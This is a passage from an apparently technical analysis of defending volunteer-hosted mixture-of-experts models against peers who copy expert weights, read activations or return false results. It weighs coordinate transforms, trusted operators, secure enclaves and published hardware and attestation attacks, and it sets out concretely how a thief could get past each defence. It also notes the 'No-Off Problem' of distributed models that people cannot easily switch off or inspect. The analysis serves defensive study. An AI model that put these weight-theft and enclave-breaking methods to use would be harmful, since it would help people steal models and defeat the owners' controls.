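The algebra also covers sums of parts multiplied by gate values, so the method appears to work for mixture-of-experts layers. With row vectors, as in the example, such a layer computes

Σ gᵢ(x) φ(xUᵢ) Vᵢ

where Uᵢ stands for the matrices that expert i applies first, φ for its nonlinear function and Vᵢ for its last matrix. To change the coordinates of the layer's input by T and those of its output by T′, every host replaces Uᵢ with T⁻¹Uᵢ and Vᵢ with VᵢT′. Whoever runs the router multiplies its matrix by T⁻¹ as well, and the router then makes the same choices as before.

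The difficulty is that all the experts in a layer read the same activation, so they need the same T. The trainer adds their outputs, so they also need the same T′. Long and colleagues give the same rule for any parts whose outputs go to the same place. Nobody appears to have tested transforms on separately hosted experts, so the rest of this subsection is based on the algebra.

In a pipeline with three copies of each stage, six computers learn the transform between two stages. A DeepSeek-V3 layer with three copies of each of its 256 experts has 768 places whose hosts have to learn T and T′. A thief with 1% of the places has a 99.96% chance of having at least one in a given layer, compared with a 6% chance of having at least one of the six computers in the pipeline.

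A host that stays in the layer can save every transform instead of deleting it. A thief could leave one expert running in each of the 58 expert layers, which takes five gaming cards, and use other machines to copy experts. The thief could then use the saved transforms to convert all the copies to the same version. Experts copied early in training would still be out of date, but no more so than without transforms.

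This defense is strong only if nobody saves the transforms, and a project cannot check that hundreds of strangers per layer have deleted them. If they all have, a thief with 1% of the places can use only the experts it holds at any one time, about 3% of the total, because older copies no longer fit.

Even a thief who saved nothing could work out the missing transforms for a finished model by copying the same four experts at two different times. The two versions of their weights give enough equations to solve for both T and T′. During training, the weights also change for other reasons, so the solution would only be approximate.

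Trainers are a bigger problem. Each one has to apply every transform to its own copy of the shared layers, so one dishonest trainer learns the transforms for the whole model. The method is therefore of little use in a network where anyone can become a trainer.

The overhead would also be higher than in the tests. T has 7,168 × 7,168 numbers, or 51 million, compared with 44 million weights in one expert. Sending T and T′ at four bytes per number would take 33 seconds on a 100-megabit connection, longer than the 30 seconds between transforms in the inference test. The peers could instead generate both matrices from a short shared random number, but then a thief would only need to save that number. Long and colleagues' design also adds four matrices of this size to every layer, which for DeepSeek-V3 would add 12.5 billion numbers to the 17 billion weights in the shared layers.

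A project might instead give each expert its own secret transform, which the trainer would apply before each call and undo afterwards. The hosts would then learn nothing about each other's transforms. But the trainer would do 103 million multiplications per call, while the expert itself needs only 44 million, so it would be quicker to run the expert locally. Simpler transforms, such as shuffling the numbers in each vector, take almost no computation but are easier for hosts to undo.

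### A trusted operator for the router and shared layers

If a trusted organization runs the router and the shared layers, volunteers can copy only the experts. If expert servers also answer only requests that the operator has signed, outsiders can't send them harmful gradients or query an expert to imitate it. Nobody could run the model without the operator, so the operator could also enforce the rule Ryabinin and Gusev had in mind, that participants use the finished model in proportion to their contribution.

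The main drawbacks are the bandwidth required and the dependence on one organization. In the training run estimated earlier, the connection would have to carry about 10 terabits per second. If the operator shuts down, the volunteers are left with experts they can't use. If someone breaks into the operator's servers, all the shared weights may leak at once.

Pluralis has moved away from central machines of this kind. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, peers in its Pluralis-13B run of September 2026 sent activations directly to one another rather than through centralized trainers, as before. But that run split the model by layers, which needs far less traffic.

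Hosts can still copy their own experts, return false outputs and read activations. Recovering text from those activations would be harder, because hosts would no longer have the shared layers to produce training examples for a decoder. But if the finished model is open to the public, a host can send it prompts and look for the matching activations on its own machine.

Keeping the shared layers secret also protects less when a project fine-tunes an open model. A thief can download the original shared layers, which would probably still work fairly well with the stolen experts unless fine-tuning changed the model a lot.

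A central operator with the only copy of the shared layers could switch the model off by withholding them. Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the main new risk of networks that spread a model over many owners' machines. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online, and owners who earn money from it have a reason not to leave. Time-varying transforms don't help with this, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that the transforms prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights.

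### Secure enclaves on peers' machines

Another approach is to keep the weights in a secure enclave on the peer's machine. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer designed so that the owner can't read or change it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. It also signs a statement of which software it has started, a process called attestation. A project can check this statement before it sends any weights.

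If enclaves worked perfectly, they would address all three harms, because the machine's owner couldn't copy the experts, read the activations or alter the software to return false results. Only attacks that use the approved software as intended, such as training on text written to plant a backdoor, would still work.

Confidential computing has a modest effect on speed when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without it on a server with eight B200 cards. With protection on, well-configured models ran 1% to 3% slower when answering questions and 10% to 13% slower in training, while badly configured software ran 30% to 40% slower. Nearly all the slowdown came from encrypting data sent between chips, so experts that each fit on one card might slow down less than the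 models did in the training test. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

The hardware is a greater obstacle. Intel and AMD offer these enclaves on server processors, and Nvidia offers the matching mode on data-center cards, but not on the gaming cards that Ryabinin and Gusev's volunteers would have. The B200, one of those data-center cards, has 183 GB of usable memory, so 50 of them could hold all of DeepSeek-V3's experts for training. Seven eight-card servers would be enough, and renting them would cost about $350 an hour at the price Cruz gives. A project that needs so few machines could rent them from a cloud company instead of relying on strangers' computers.

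According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), Nvidia's mode controls which programs can read the card's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who probed the memory chips could therefore recover the weights. Asad and Grunseid say the weights are encrypted in the card's memory too, but they assume the protection is secure, and Jain and colleagues' account is more specific.

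Jain and colleagues scatter the weights around the card's memory so that a raw copy of that memory makes little sense. They designed this for attackers outside the server and don't claim it works against someone who controls the operating system, as a peer's owner does.

### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

Researchers have broken server enclaves repeatedly since 2025, often with cheap equipment. KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM, which extracts protected data using an interposer that costs less than 50 euros. The interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

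In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent under $1,000 building an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory. It exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer can therefore learn which encrypted value corresponds to which step of a calculation, then work out the secret key by watching the processor sign a statement. They extracted an Intel attestation key this way and used it to sign false statements for programs running without protection. They could also present the attestation of an Nvidia card in another computer as their own.

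For a network of strangers, a stolen key is worse than one broken enclave. The thief could use it to make ordinary computers look like protected ones, then save the experts that the project sends them. The project could limit how many machines use the same key, but it first has to notice the problem.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller interposer that uses $159 worth of parts and that an attacker can install in minutes. It makes the memory ignore selected write commands, so the processor later reads old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel's system, the attacker can start a modified virtual machine and obtain a valid attestation for the original software. In Intel's default mode, the attacker can also try to switch another protected machine into debug mode, which exposes its memory, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working.

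Chip makers mostly don't promise to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are meant to prevent. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors. Both companies assume that a data center keeps attackers away from the machine, but in a volunteer network the possible attacker owns the machine and keeps it at home.

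Some attacks need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's enclaves that lets whoever controls the host read and change protected memory or forge attestations. Another, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan.

A client connecting to an enclave can check the attestation of a genuine server and still send its data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers who found this weakness tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented it.

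Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data center, or accepting only processors on an approved list. Several blockchain projects are adding such checks. These checks make enclaves much more credible, but they exclude the home computers that Learning@home was meant to use. Without these checks, enclaves would stop curious owners from looking at their computers' memory, but not a thief willing to spend a few hundred dollars on parts.

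Some designs need only a small enclave and run most of the computation on an ordinary graphics card. The enclave gives the card disguised weights for the large multiplications, then corrects the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists eight such schemes, which use shuffling, rescaling, added masks or a few weights kept in the enclave, and describes many of them as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks.

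These schemes have a poor record so far. ArrowCloak added a mask to resist an earlier attack, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it by exploiting a regular pattern in the mask. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found a more general flaw in schemes that save time by reusing a fixed set of secret values prepared in advance. An attacker can collect many results and solve for the secrets. Peers hosting experts would be well placed to do this because they process millions of vectors.

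### Caps on experts per peer

A project could limit how many experts each participant may host. Long and colleagues suggest a similar rule for pipelines, requiring all of a participant's computers to stay in the same stage.

Limiting how many experts a participant holds at one time gives little protection, because the participant can copy a dozen experts, return them and ask for more. Giving each participant the same dozen experts every time, even after it leaves and returns, is much stronger, because a thief then needs a new identity for each new set. If sets are assigned at random, collecting 99% of DeepSeek-V3's experts would take about 5,700 identities, instead of 5,700 visits by one participant.

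Such a cap works only if identities are hard to get. On an open network, the thief can create 5,700 accounts with a short program. Long and colleagues would require every newcomer to prove it has a working computer and then join a waiting list, with priority for those who have waited longest. This slows the thief, but one computer can still go through the process many times under different names.

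Long suggests that participants put up deposits, which they lose if a check shows that their work was wrong. Deposits would give limited protection against copying, because a peer that copies weights still does correct work. The project would have no reason to keep the deposit, so the thief would only have to tie up the money for a while.

Checking people's real identities would be more effective, but it would deter some volunteers, and someone would have to store the records. It would also do much less to stop peers from reading or falsifying results, because even two people hosting a dozen experts each could do either for about half of all tokens.

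### Changing which expert is which

Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that a model's operator could make routing traces harder to decode by renumbering the experts from time to time, so that a decoder trained on older traces goes out of date. The model's answers would stay the same as long as the operator reordered the router's rows to match. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how well this works or how much overhead it adds.

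Renumbering alone takes almost no work, but it would hide little in a volunteer network. An observer watching a trainer's connection can see which machines the trainer contacts, and expert 17 stays on the same machine when its number changes to 203. In Learning@home, an expert's row and column determine its score, so the project could only rename whole rows and columns, not individual experts.

To mislead such an observer, the project has to move the experts to different machines. For each move, each host of a finished model would download about 1 GB for a dozen experts, which takes around 85 seconds on a 100-megabit connection. But every move also gives the weights to new hosts. If the project moved its experts every day to protect users' text, a thief with 1% of the network would collect half of them in just over three weeks, at the rate calculated earlier.

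Renumbering doesn't make stolen experts much harder to use either. A thief who has the router must work out which of the router's 256 rows in a layer belongs to each stolen expert. A host receives an activation only when its expert's score is among the eight highest, so a single activation rules out 248 rows. Two or three unrelated activations would usually leave only the right one.
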